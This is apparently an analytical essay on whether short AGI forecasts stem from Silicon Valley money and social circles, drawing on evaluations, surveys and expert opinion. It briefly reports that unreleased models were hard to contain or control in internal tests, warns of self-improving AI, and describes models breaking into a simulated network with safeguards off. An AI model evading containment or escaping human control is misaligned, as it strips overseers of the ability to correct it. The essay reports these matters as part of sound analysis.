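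O'Sullivan also thinks the prediction could partly fulfil itself, because money and young researchers move into large language models, other kinds of AI are neglected, and fewer alternatives to the predicted future remain. This is a good reason to worry about who makes the forecasts. But if belief in AGI attracts funding for the research that produces it, hype makes short timelines more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are false.

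His history of the idea also weakens the marketing claim. He traces superintelligence back to the mathematicians John von Neumann in the 1950s and I. J. Good in the 1960s, neither of whom was selling an AI product, so marketing may explain why the idea spread so far but not how it began. His description of slipping dates also no longer holds, since the AI Futures Project and others moved theirs closer in 2026.

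O'Sullivan's argument about what politicians neglect is stronger. Amazon's warehouse workers carry devices that calculate their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. Content moderators, many of them in poor countries, watch recordings of extreme violence to train AI filters. Governments could regulate both kinds of work now. He wants citizens' assemblies to have real authority over uses such as facial recognition, and he wants developers to be required to show that a system is safe before they release it. He says that none of this depends on whether AGI arrives, so his policy argument doesn't require the forecasts to be false.

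### Europeans who take the forecasts seriously

Not all European visitors to California come home sceptical. Maartje Schulz, who introduces the European Liberal Forum's *Designing Europe's Future* (2025), was struck on a study trip by the "tremendous excitement" about AI among politicians in both American parties and company founders in San Francisco. She would still "definitely not" hold up the United States as a model for Europe.

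In April 2026 the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on the most advanced models, consulted more than 100 experts, a broader source of advice than three chief executives and a professor. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), the experts said that even simple tasks had been difficult for AI about three years earlier, and that it was now close to being too capable for the tests used to measure it. They thought the next one or two years could be decisive for Europe. The report isn't the Commission's official position, and some of the experts came from AI developers and investors who would benefit from European spending.

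Other Europeans accept that AI may soon be dangerous and conclude that the EU should be tougher on the companies. Federico Faroldi, director of the research centre CERNAI at the University of Pavia, signed an open letter urging von der Leyen to make full use of her powers over the most advanced models. Bengio, Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament also signed it. These signatories want the law enforced against AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with O'Sullivan's view that such fears mainly serve companies that want little regulation.

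The most senior European politician to take this view is the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that AI might be approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his response. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people keep control of AI, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts check their work. He gave no date for AGI but said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

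Like von der Leyen, Burnham had been listening to the people who build AI. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and planned to call Altman. But he also had a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced models, and he published it the same day. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders told him there were "no known methods" for ensuring a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

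The letter included figures on how far the companies had automated their own research. OpenAI's researchers each direct almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day they work, up from half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, AI leads 26 percent of research and development. Both figures come from the companies, so a critic could object that Burnham was relying on the same people as von der Leyen. But the letter also cited the institute's own safety tests and METR's estimate that models are improving about twice as fast as before. These sources are much closer to the impartial evidence that the 2025 signatories had told the Commission to seek.

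O'Sullivan would probably not be reassured. A year earlier he had criticised the institute for concentrating on extreme, hypothetical risks, and said the taskforce it grew out of had links to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety research. Some European commentators were more impressed. ai-monitor's German-language *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) said that AI that designs its own successors had long sounded like a thought experiment for Silicon Valley conferences, but was now the subject of an official government document.

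### Distance from the industry, and reasons to doubt it

Europe has few leading AI companies. That may help its critics judge claims about AGI more objectively, because most of the letter's signatories won't lose their jobs or savings if investors stop believing in AGI. But critics could also have motives to doubt it. If AGI is a mirage, Europe has lost nothing important by falling behind, and people who have argued for years that machines can't reason don't have to admit a mistake.

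Rivalry with America doesn't explain most of this criticism well. Shrishak and Birhane object to European data centres and chatbots, which someone who only wanted Europe to beat Silicon Valley would welcome. LeCun has a much clearer interest in telling Europeans that the Americans are on the wrong path, because his start-up is partly in Paris.

Europe's weakness also gives the believers motives, since a firm that wants a subsidy has good reason to say that the next two years will be decisive. When von der Leyen announced the gigafactories, more than 60 European companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral, were promoting AI investment alongside her. In 2026 she chose Snabe as AI envoy. He has a role at the German manufacturer Siemens and sat on advisory boards at Google Cloud and another AI company. He agreed to suspend both advisory board memberships, according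 to Newswav's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*, and the Commission saw no conflict in his position at Siemens. Some members of the European Parliament say that Siemens tried to weaken the EU's AI law.

Britain doesn't fit either pattern neatly. Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned, and the government has its own testing institute. Burnham has both better information and closer contact with the industry, and either could explain his greater alarm.

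The Commission has some means of checking the companies' claims itself. Its AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in a safety unit where most have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But these staff can only test models they have access to. In June 2026, American authorities made Anthropic block access to its latest models on national security grounds, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. Von der Leyen, who had once relied on a forecast from Amodei, told him and the leaders of the G7 countries that Europeans needed to be able to use the best models safely.

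## The reply that outsiders have not seen the strongest systems

European officials can test only the models that companies let them use. Many insiders argue that sceptics everywhere have a similar problem, and that they expect little of AI because they haven't seen what it can do. Some say sceptics judge AI by free or outdated products. Others say sceptics don't use it for the work it does best, or that people outside the companies can't see the strongest models at all.

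Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known claim of this kind in June 2024. In a passage quoted in Rose-Hulman's university slides, *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that only a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and at the AI companies, had "situational awareness". He counted himself among them. His first chapter, "From GPT-4 to AGI: Counting the OOMs", extrapolates from orders of magnitude of growth in computing power and from better methods. Anyone could look up much of this evidence, and the argument didn't depend on secret models. He was mainly claiming that few people had drawn the right conclusion from public evidence. A visit to OpenAI wouldn't have changed the mind of a critic who disagreed with the extrapolation.

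He also has a financial stake in the outcome. Situational Awareness LP, the San Francisco investment firm he founded that year, invests in companies that develop AI and tries to identify companies that AI will disrupt.

### Free and outdated products

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, brought the argument to a much wider audience in February 2026. In *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), he wrote that most people use free versions of AI tools, which are "over a year behind" what paying customers get. He compared judging AI by these versions to judging smartphones by using a flip phone. He granted that people who thought ChatGPT made things up when they tried it in 2023 or early 2024 were right.

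He said his job had changed completely. He would describe an app in plain English and leave his computer for four hours. When he returned, the AI had written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through the buttons and fixed what didn't work.

Some products really are that far behind. In April 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, because it ran on a much older and weaker model. People might reasonably expect an AI they can speak with to be the smartest one available, so many were probably judging the whole field by it.

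If METR's trend is right, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year when they double every 3.6 months (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), and more than threefold even when they double every seven months. Someone who dismisses AI agents because a free chatbot got a question wrong is therefore making a mistake.

Few of the published critics are judging AI by weaker systems. Narayanan's team measured the reliability of models from three leading companies. LeCun spent 12 years at Meta, and Naam's low estimates of AI's usefulness at work come from OpenAI's and Google's data. Cowen already shares the builders' optimism about the models. His doubts concern universities and drug regulators, and access to a stronger model wouldn't help him understand those any better.

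Shumer writes that anyone who still thinks AI is "hitting a wall" hasn't used current models, has an incentive to play them down or is relying on an experience from 2024. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply with almost the same title, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed with him that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

The weak products also matter in their own right. Fowler (2026) writes in *Fragments* that he regularly uses free chatbots to understand what most people experience, although many of his colleagues at the consultancy Thoughtworks work with far better systems. He finds that the chatbots are usually useful but that their unreliability undermines much of the benefit. A shopkeeper who uses a free chatbot may be right about what AI is doing for the shop, even if badly wrong about the best AI in the world.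 Forecasts of economic change have to account for both the best systems and the effects of the ones people use.

### The work AI does best

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, gave the most careful version of the argument in April 2026. He wrote that people who are amazed by AI and people who laugh at it are talking past each other. As Willison quotes him, ChatGPT's voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's best paid programming agent could work for an hour to reorganise an entire code base. Even someone paying $200 a month might not notice much progress if they only asked for advice or help with writing.

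Karpathy gave two reasons for the uneven progress. Reinforcement learning works better on programs, which a computer can test, than on essays. Businesses also pay more for programming, so AI companies assign more staff to it.

In October he divided the world's population into four groups, as InternetUA reports.

| Experience of AI | Karpathy's estimate | What these people see |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 6 billion | Very little |
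| Occasional use of free chatbots | 1 to 2 billion | A better search engine and a help with writing |
| Professional use of the best public models for technical work | 20 million | Agents that finish complex projects from a single request |
| Internal access to the strongest models | 5,000 | Thousands of agents that work together for weeks |

The numbers are Karpathy's rough guesses, but the uneven experience of AI behind them is familiar. 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) describes a programmer who is thrilled that an agent has rewritten a whole project, and a boss who complains that ChatGPT invented facts in an email. Both are describing real experiences. Karpathy told readers that some of his non-technical friends find AI little help at work, and that he understands why.

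Anyone who accepts that concedes a lot to the critics. If AI does little for a sales manager, she isn't ignorant for saying so. An insider can reply that AI will change sales as it has changed programming, but this is a forecast, and using an excellent programming agent every day isn't direct evidence for it. The forecast generalizes from software to other work, which is the step critics call parochial.

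Shumer takes that step confidently. He writes that what happened to technology workers is about to happen in law, finance, medicine and other fields, and that the people building AI expect this to take one to five years. As evidence he mentions partners at major law firms, including a managing partner who spends hours a day using AI and finds it significantly better every couple of months. But these partners contacted Shumer for advice because they were already impressed, and lawyers who tried the same tools and gave up had no reason to write to him.

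Critics can also argue that the forecasters are the ones who lack relevant experience. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay predicting superintelligence by 2030, one reader asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day, "because I do, and this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that he does use it daily. He agreed with part of the complaint, since he had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, and he thinks it is wrong to look at GPT-6 and assume it can automate all white-collar work.

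Insiders have a stronger argument when they say that people who try AI only briefly underrate it. Fowler met coaches who take programmers away from their normal jobs for a week or two to teach them to work with agents. If programmers need that much help in the field where AI is strongest, an accountant who briefly tries a chatbot has learned little about what it could do. The need for training also supports the critics' view that adoption will be slow, since a firm with 10,000 employees can't send them all away for two weeks at once.

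### Models that outsiders can't try

In 2024, the year Aschenbrenner made his claim, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told Fortune that the company had capable models in its laboratories but that they were "not that far ahead" of what people could use for free. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* noted that some people had been speculating that OpenAI was hiding advanced systems.

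By late 2026 the situation seemed to have reversed. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them. According to InternetUA, Karpathy similarly says the 5,000 see internal systems whose agents find unknown flaws in software, make scientific discoveries and solve mathematical problems that might take the best specialists years.

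The two accounts are more than two years apart, so they don't contradict each other. Together they imply that the argument from hidden models was weak when Aschenbrenner wrote and is much stronger now. A critic who learned in 2024 to ignore hints about secret breakthroughs may be wrong to keep ignoring them.

But a hidden lead can explain only a small gap between forecasts. If the companies' internal models are six months ahead and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the internal models' horizons would be about three times as long as those of public models. An outsider who extended the same trend from public models would then forecast AGI six months later than an insider, so if the insider said 2028, the outsider would say 2028 or 2029. Someone who says 2045 must disagree about something else, such as whether the trend will continue or whether long horizons in software lead to AGI.

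The lead would matter more if the unreleased models could do something that critics think today's methods will never achieve. For example, a model that learned a new job over several months, as a person does, would answer one of the main objections to scaling. Critics would be less surprised by larger groups of agents working together, even if the results were impressive.

### Whether closeness improves judgement

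Karpathy had plenty of access to AI systems when he was a sceptic. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that it would take about ten years to make agents that could work like an employee or an intern. He had just spent more than a month building nanochat, a simple working copy of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code, and had found AI agents "not net useful" for it.

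His examples came from code that ran on eight chips at once, with his own method for keeping them in sync. The models kept steering him toward the standard method because it appeared so often in the internet text they were trained on. They also added safety checks he didn't want and used out-of-date commands. He thought they were bad at writing code that nobody had written before, which is mostly what AI research needs, and said this was why his timelines were longer than other people's. He called the results "slop" and wondered whether the industry was exaggerating to raise money.

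Two months later Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By March 2026, according to 凤凰网, he had almost stopped writing code himself and called his state of mind "AI psychosis". In May he joined Anthropic to work on pre-training, the huge training runs that give its models their core knowledge (Axios: *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026).

Karpathy now has a financial reason to be impressed, but he changed his mind months before he took the job. His ten-year estimate for agents that can replace employees could still be right. But he clearly did not foresee how soon agents would take over his own programming, although he was one of the best-informed people in the world and used the tools every day. He knew from using the models what they could do that month, but this helped him very little in predicting what they would do by Christmas.

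People can even misjudge how much AI is helping them while they are using it. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI.

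The group was small, and people who know a project well gain less from help than newcomers do. The trial also used the tools of early 2025, so the 19 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for AI today, and METR's later assessment of Anthropic attributed most of a large speed-up to AI. The trial is more useful for showing the gap between how fast the developers felt and how fast they were. One of the AI Futures Project's methods for predicting when research will be automated extrapolates from the speed-up that staff say they get from AI, and those staff could also be misjudging it, in either direction.

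People closer to AI development do seem to forecast its capabilities better. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18 months.

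That is a good record for people with so much money at stake, although predicting six months for something that takes 18 is a threefold error. The record also covers only predictions of what AI can do. A company leader who has often been right about the next model has no similar record of predicting how soon insurance firms will reorganise around it.

### Evaluators with access and nothing to sell

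METR and the UK AI Security Institute both test advanced models without selling them, so their evidence is useful, though neither is entirely detached. METR is based in Berkeley, and its staff belong to much the same circle of researchers and forecasters as the people they assess. The institute is a government body in London, further from the companies' money and social life, but O'Sullivan has objected to its roots in effective altruism.

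The institute largely agrees with the insiders about capability. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on its hardest simulated company network. Both OpenAI models broke into the network without help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

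The institute also explained what made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Readers can decide how much to discount the result for each of these, which they can't do with a researcher's feeling of vertigo.

METR's conclusions are also mixed. It has measured fast progress on software tasks but doubts that this progress carries over to real jobs. The evaluators therefore support the insiders' claim that outsiders who rely on free chatbots are out of date, but not the claim that anyone who saw the best models would expect the whole economy to change by 2030.

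The response to METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much an independent check can matter. Mowshowitz reported in November that many people reconsidered their timelines because of it, even though companies had been making similar claims about themselves for months. However, most of the people he covers already followed AI closely.

Even this kind of access has limits. Tadepalli wrote a guide to METR's assessment that largely confirmed its findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) reports becoming less comfortable with the position the guide endorsed. METR studied how far Anthropic has automated AI research, not whether automated researchers could go on to build AI that beats experts in every field. That second step may require data from outside AI research that the automated researchers couldn't collect quickly. Someone who already doubted that step would have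 no reason to change their mind because of METR's findings, even if the findings are accurate.

### What access can and can't show

A person who uses an unreleased model can learn what it does on the tasks they give it, but not how quickly hospitals, factories or courts will change, because that depends on what happens in those places. The head of a hospital's records department may know more about how quickly a hospital will change than any of the 5,000 people Karpathy refers to.

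In October 2026 Fowler spent a weekend at Foocamp, an event run by the technology publisher O'Reilly, among people he described as on the bleeding edge. It felt to him "very much like being in a bubble". He kept hearing about how little large companies were doing with AI. Another participant compared these companies to people who have bought a Swiss army knife and only use the toothpick.

Fowler thought the companies had decent reasons. A manufacturer can't risk its factories stopping the way a start-up can risk its website going down. Big organisations also have unsolved security risks and procedures that many people have built up over years. Much of their data is in too poor a state for agents to use. He was struck by how little anyone at Foocamp discussed the data problem, which suggests that people can know the best AI systems very well and still overlook one of the main things delaying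 their use.

Shumer partly agrees. He writes that the effects of AI will "take some time to ripple through the economy", and expects regulation, legal liability and institutional inertia to slow adoption in some industries. Trying the best models, as he advises, would correct many people's views of what AI can do, but they still wouldn't learn from it how long those effects will take to spread.

A further difficulty is that a reasonable person might barely react to insiders' sincere testimony about hidden models, even though the insiders know far more, because enthusiasm and money might lead them to say much the same if there were no great leap. To take invented numbers, suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the companies have made such a leap in secret. If insiders would announce a leap 90 percent of the time when it was real and 60 percent of the time when it wasn't,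 their announcement should raise the sceptic's estimate only to 39 percent. If an independent tester would confirm a real leap 80 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent of the time, a confirmation should raise the same 30 percent to 77 percent.

Companies can show outsiders some of what a model can do without releasing it. If an unreleased model proves a theorem, mathematicians can check the proof. If it finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can confirm the flaw. Claims about ordinary office work are much harder to check this way, because someone would need to watch the model do the job for weeks to see whether it could be trusted.

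The abilities that would impress a sceptic, such as breaking into networks, also give a company a good safety reason to keep a model from the public. If companies withhold more of their strongest models, outsiders will know less about what AI can do and will depend more on the few evaluators the companies let in.

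## Whether a belief's origin counts against it

Outsiders who can't test the strongest models have to decide how far to trust the people who can. Critics who complain about San Francisco's social circles and money are in effect telling them to discount what people there believe because of how they came to believe it.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he had worked out that benzene molecules are rings after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but chemists later confirmed by better methods that he was right. Similarly, even if living in San Francisco makes people expect AGI by 2030, AGI might still arrive by then.

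### When agreement is evidence

A belief's origin matters when someone cites the fact that people hold it as evidence that it's true. Most people can't judge AI research for themselves, so they may reason that if thousands of well-informed engineers expect AGI soon, the engineers are probably right. But this agreement is weak evidence if the engineers would have agreed whether or not the claim was true. The same applies to insiders' testimony about models the public can't see.

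When money and friendship encourage people in a city to believe a claim, their agreement can be weak evidence that it is true. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider gives a claim a 20 percent chance before hearing what anyone in the city thinks, so that 20 of 100 such claims would be true. People in the city might agree with 90 percent of the true claims and 60 percent of the false ones, which makes 18 true claims and 48 false ones. Their agreement should then raise the outsider's estimate only to 27 percent (18/66). A more sceptical community might agree with 60 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, which makes 12 true and 8 false. Its agreement should raise the estimate to 60 percent (12/20), even though it misses more of the true claims.

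Neither figure is below 20 percent. A critic who shows that insiders would believe in short timelines whether or not they were right gives the outsider a reason to ignore their agreement and go back to 20 percent. The outsider would need evidence about AI to go lower.

The number of believers matters less than how many of them reached the belief independently. Agreement among ten people with the first city's habits would raise a 20 percent probability to about 94 percent if each had reached the belief independently, but to only 27 percent if nine of them had picked it up from the tenth.

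All of this applies to opinions. METR's measurements would be the same regardless of whom its staff socialized with. But a community's interests can affect what it chooses to measure, and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks.

### Friends and money

San Francisco's AI researchers are far from independent of one another. American Affairs' *Between Hype and History*, a review of a book of interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, calls the book "a community talking to itself". The reviewer writes that many people at the leading companies took the same degrees, worked for the same employers or went to the same house parties, and that all seven founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI.

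The reviewer also argues that hype would have produced more uniform answers. Patel's interviewees gave dates for AGI from 2025 to 2040, and some declined to give one. This range is some evidence for the reviewer's argument, since people who were only repeating each other would probably not differ by 15 years. But Patel chose whom to interview, and the book leaves out LeCun and Marcus.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that criticises the power of technology companies, makes the financial version of the parochialism charge. It argues that the promise of imminent AGI is central to how AI companies attract investment and also protects the companies that are already ahead. Larger models need more data and computing power, which a handful of companies control. Investors and governments will keep funding larger models as long as they believe that scale leads to AGI.

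AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people use it to justify present harms by promising solutions that nobody has to describe. People who promoted earlier technologies as solutions to social problems at least had to explain how they would work. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed AI's effect on the climate by saying that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so the world should build data centres and hope that AGI solves it.

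AI Now also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, and the programme failed to meet its own goals. This shows that a government can fund work based on a belief about AI for reasons that have little to do with whether the belief is true. AI Now adds that the programme, like companies today, relied on more computing power and data instead of new science. That comparison is weaker, because the computers of the 1980s were far less powerful than today's and today's models already do useful work.

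This is a reason to discount company announcements, but it isn't evidence that they are false. AI Now relies on other sources for that evidence, mainly the AAAI survey.

Like Belsunces Gonçalves, AI Now thinks that warnings about AI also serve the industry. If so, an outsider should learn little from either the promises or the warnings. Statements against the speaker's interest are more informative. For example, Mira Murati said in 2024 that OpenAI's unreleased models were not far ahead of its free ones, although she had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

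### What outsiders bring with them

The same test applies to critics. An economist who has spent thirty years explaining why American growth stays near 2 percent would probably doubt a forecast of 20 percent even if it were right. A professor who has written that language models can't reason has a reputation to protect, as do some of the European critics. People who live far from the industry may also be late to learn of changes in it.

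Suppose economists would doubt 90 percent of false claims about fast AI progress and 70 percent of true ones. Of the same 100 claims, they would doubt 72 false ones and 14 true ones. Their doubt should therefore lower an estimate of 20 percent only to about 16 percent (14/86), a change no larger than the one San Francisco's agreement produces.

There is some evidence that economists do reason this way. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists to explain their forecasts in writing. The economists mostly cited factors such as historical growth rates, slow adoption and an ageing population. The researchers concluded that these reasons depended more on what the economists already thought about economies and institutions than on how capable they assumed AI would be. They also suspected that respondents stuck too closely to past growth figures,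 which the survey displayed prominently.

An economist's professional prior is more than a prejudice, because it draws on a long record of steady growth that a good economist wouldn't ignore. But an economist could have cited the same record in 2015, so it can't reflect anything learned about AI since then.

### Surveys that compare the groups

If short timelines were mainly a product of the industry's money and social life, people who work in AI should expect far more from AI than economists or professional forecasters do. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked all three groups the same questions, using three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an expert five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical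 tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The "AI experts" in the table are 27 people from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy.

| Group | People | Average chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Median growth forecast for 2030 | Median for 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 62% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
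| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 59% | 2.4% | 4.5% |

The groups barely differ on how capable AI will be in 2030, but AI experts expect very capable AI to produce noticeably faster long-run economic growth than economists do. Economists also disagree with each other mainly about AI's effect on growth. Differences over what a given level of AI would do to growth explained about 16 percent of the spread in their forecasts for 2030, while differences over how fast AI would improve explained 0.3 percent. Most of the remaining spread came from each economist's own uncertainty.

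These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that working in AI is enough to produce an extreme view of it. But only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, and 27 people can't represent an entire industry. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations. Their funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, also pays for a great deal of work on the dangers of advanced AI, so any pressure from it would probably have favoured more dramatic results.

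A larger and longer survey supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a monthly panel of computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. In its first three waves, 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the four groups' forecasts. Most forecasts in the panel's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted. So the people with unusual views may be the companies' leaders and the forecasters around them, more than the industry's staff.

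The panel answered the question about scenarios in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the other study, and its median AI expert gave 23 percent. Computer scientists were lower, at 15 percent. Such percentages can be easy to misread. When the panel first took up this question in 2025, it asked members what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario. Someone certain that a fifth of the panel would choose "rapid" should have answered 20 percent, even if they thought rapid progress had almost no chance.

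The latest AGI forecasts, from April and May 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the professional. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

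The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' answers imply a 50 percent chance of AGI only by the late 2050s, and about a 20 percent chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). In November, Lifland and colleagues expected AI to do research better than any human team in 2027. They don't work for AI companies, so a salary from one can't explain their forecast, but friendship might explain it.

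Different social circles don't fully explain the difference in dates, since Lifland and colleagues had seen METR's assessment of Anthropic and the panel had not. The panel may also be too cautious about the near future. Its median expert expected the longest tasks that AI could do with 80 percent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

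The panel's views have been moving closer to those of the insiders. Its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating from superforecasters who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts' rating did. Superforecasters earn their reputations by being right about many subjects and have no obvious stake in AI, so their shift is better evidence than another company announcement.

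80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. It concludes that none of the forecasts is especially reliable, and that together they neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

### Believers elsewhere and doubters nearby

The geography of short timelines also doesn't fit the parochialism charge very well. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London, and in 2011 Legg was already giving even odds of AGI by 2028. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal have also warned about AI, though their warnings don't amount to short timelines.

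A critic can answer that these men belong to the same network even if they live in different cities. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, was Hinton's student in Toronto. But LeCun also worked under Hinton there and came to the opposite view of language models, so people in the network don't all think alike.

Some doubters belong to the San Francisco circle themselves, including Ege Erdil, who co-authored the 2023 paper that called explosive growth plausible. In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, where both then worked, Erdil and Matthew Barnett compared forecasts of when American economic growth would exceed 5 percent for a couple of years in a row. Erdil expected this to take 30 to 40 years, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. Barnett remarked that Erdil had longer timelines than most people who discuss the subject in San Francisco.

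Erdil's main reason was that AI had improved fastest at things that matter less to the economy than they seem to. Computers needed roughly 100,000 times more computing power, or equivalent software improvements, to advance from ordinary chess club player to world champion. Such a wide gap between people suggests that humans did not evolve to be good at chess. But almost everybody can adapt a plan when something goes wrong, which suggests that this ability evolved over a very long time and will be hard to build into machines. Barnett added that people overrate skills such as mathematics because few humans have them. If that is right, people in a city full of programmers and mathematicians would be especially prone to this mistake.

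Barnett also pressed Erdil on why all his recent revisions had gone in the same direction. Erdil admitted that he had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and the companies' revenue, and that he had cut his forecast for AI that can do any remote job from 40 years to 30. Forecasters who expect to revise downwards again should do so now. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his view often enough to be sure of a bias. By November 2026, when he took part in a debate on Patel's podcast, his median for full automation was 2040.

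However, while San Francisco tolerates plenty of disagreement, its doubters would be considered enthusiasts almost anywhere else. Erdil's median date for growth above 5 percent was around 2060, while the median economist in Karger and colleagues' study gave such growth only about a 10 percent chance in the late 2040s. American Affairs makes a similar observation about Andrej Karpathy and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, whom people sometimes call sceptics. They disagree with their colleagues about whether AI will bring on the singularity within years or "merely be a trillion-dollar industry".

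### Right about the direction

The philosopher Dan Williams considers himself a sceptic but declines to dismiss believers because of who they are. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) argues that AI works in many fields and that plenty of well-informed people outside the companies share the belief. For these reasons he doesn't treat believers as charlatans like Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos sold a technology that didn't work, though he writes that it would be nice to.

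Williams divides the belief into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research and so speed it up, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt only on the speed and scale. Automated research may accelerate progress less than believers expect, the resulting systems may be less powerful and more uneven, and society may change more gradually. None of this means that AI research won't be automated or that the world won't change.

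His own scepticism starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and few claims are more extraordinary than the prediction that the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen within a few years. He doesn't think this or any other sceptical argument he knows of is conclusive, so sceptics have to accept that the believers might be right. He wants that possibility to weigh heavily in collective decisions.

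Narayanan, whom Williams counts among the responsible sceptics, also expects AI to transform society, as do most of the economists in the surveys, to some degree. Because people with such different jobs and friends agree on this, San Francisco's money and parties can't be the main reason for the belief. They are more likely to have influenced the predicted dates, on which the companies' leaders and the forecasters around them differ from almost everyone else.

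The dates are also what a government most needs to know. A minister who accepts only that AI will eventually do most office work can't tell whether to rebuild unemployment insurance by 2028 or by 2045.

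## How both sides' predictions fared in 2025 and 2026

The minister could choose between 2028 and 2045 by checking whose earlier predictions were right. Enough predictions came due in 2025 and 2026 to compare the two sides, but anyone can bias the comparison by quoting selectively. For example, a critic can quote what Dario Amodei said about programming to make insiders look wrong, and an insider can respond with what superforecasters said about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

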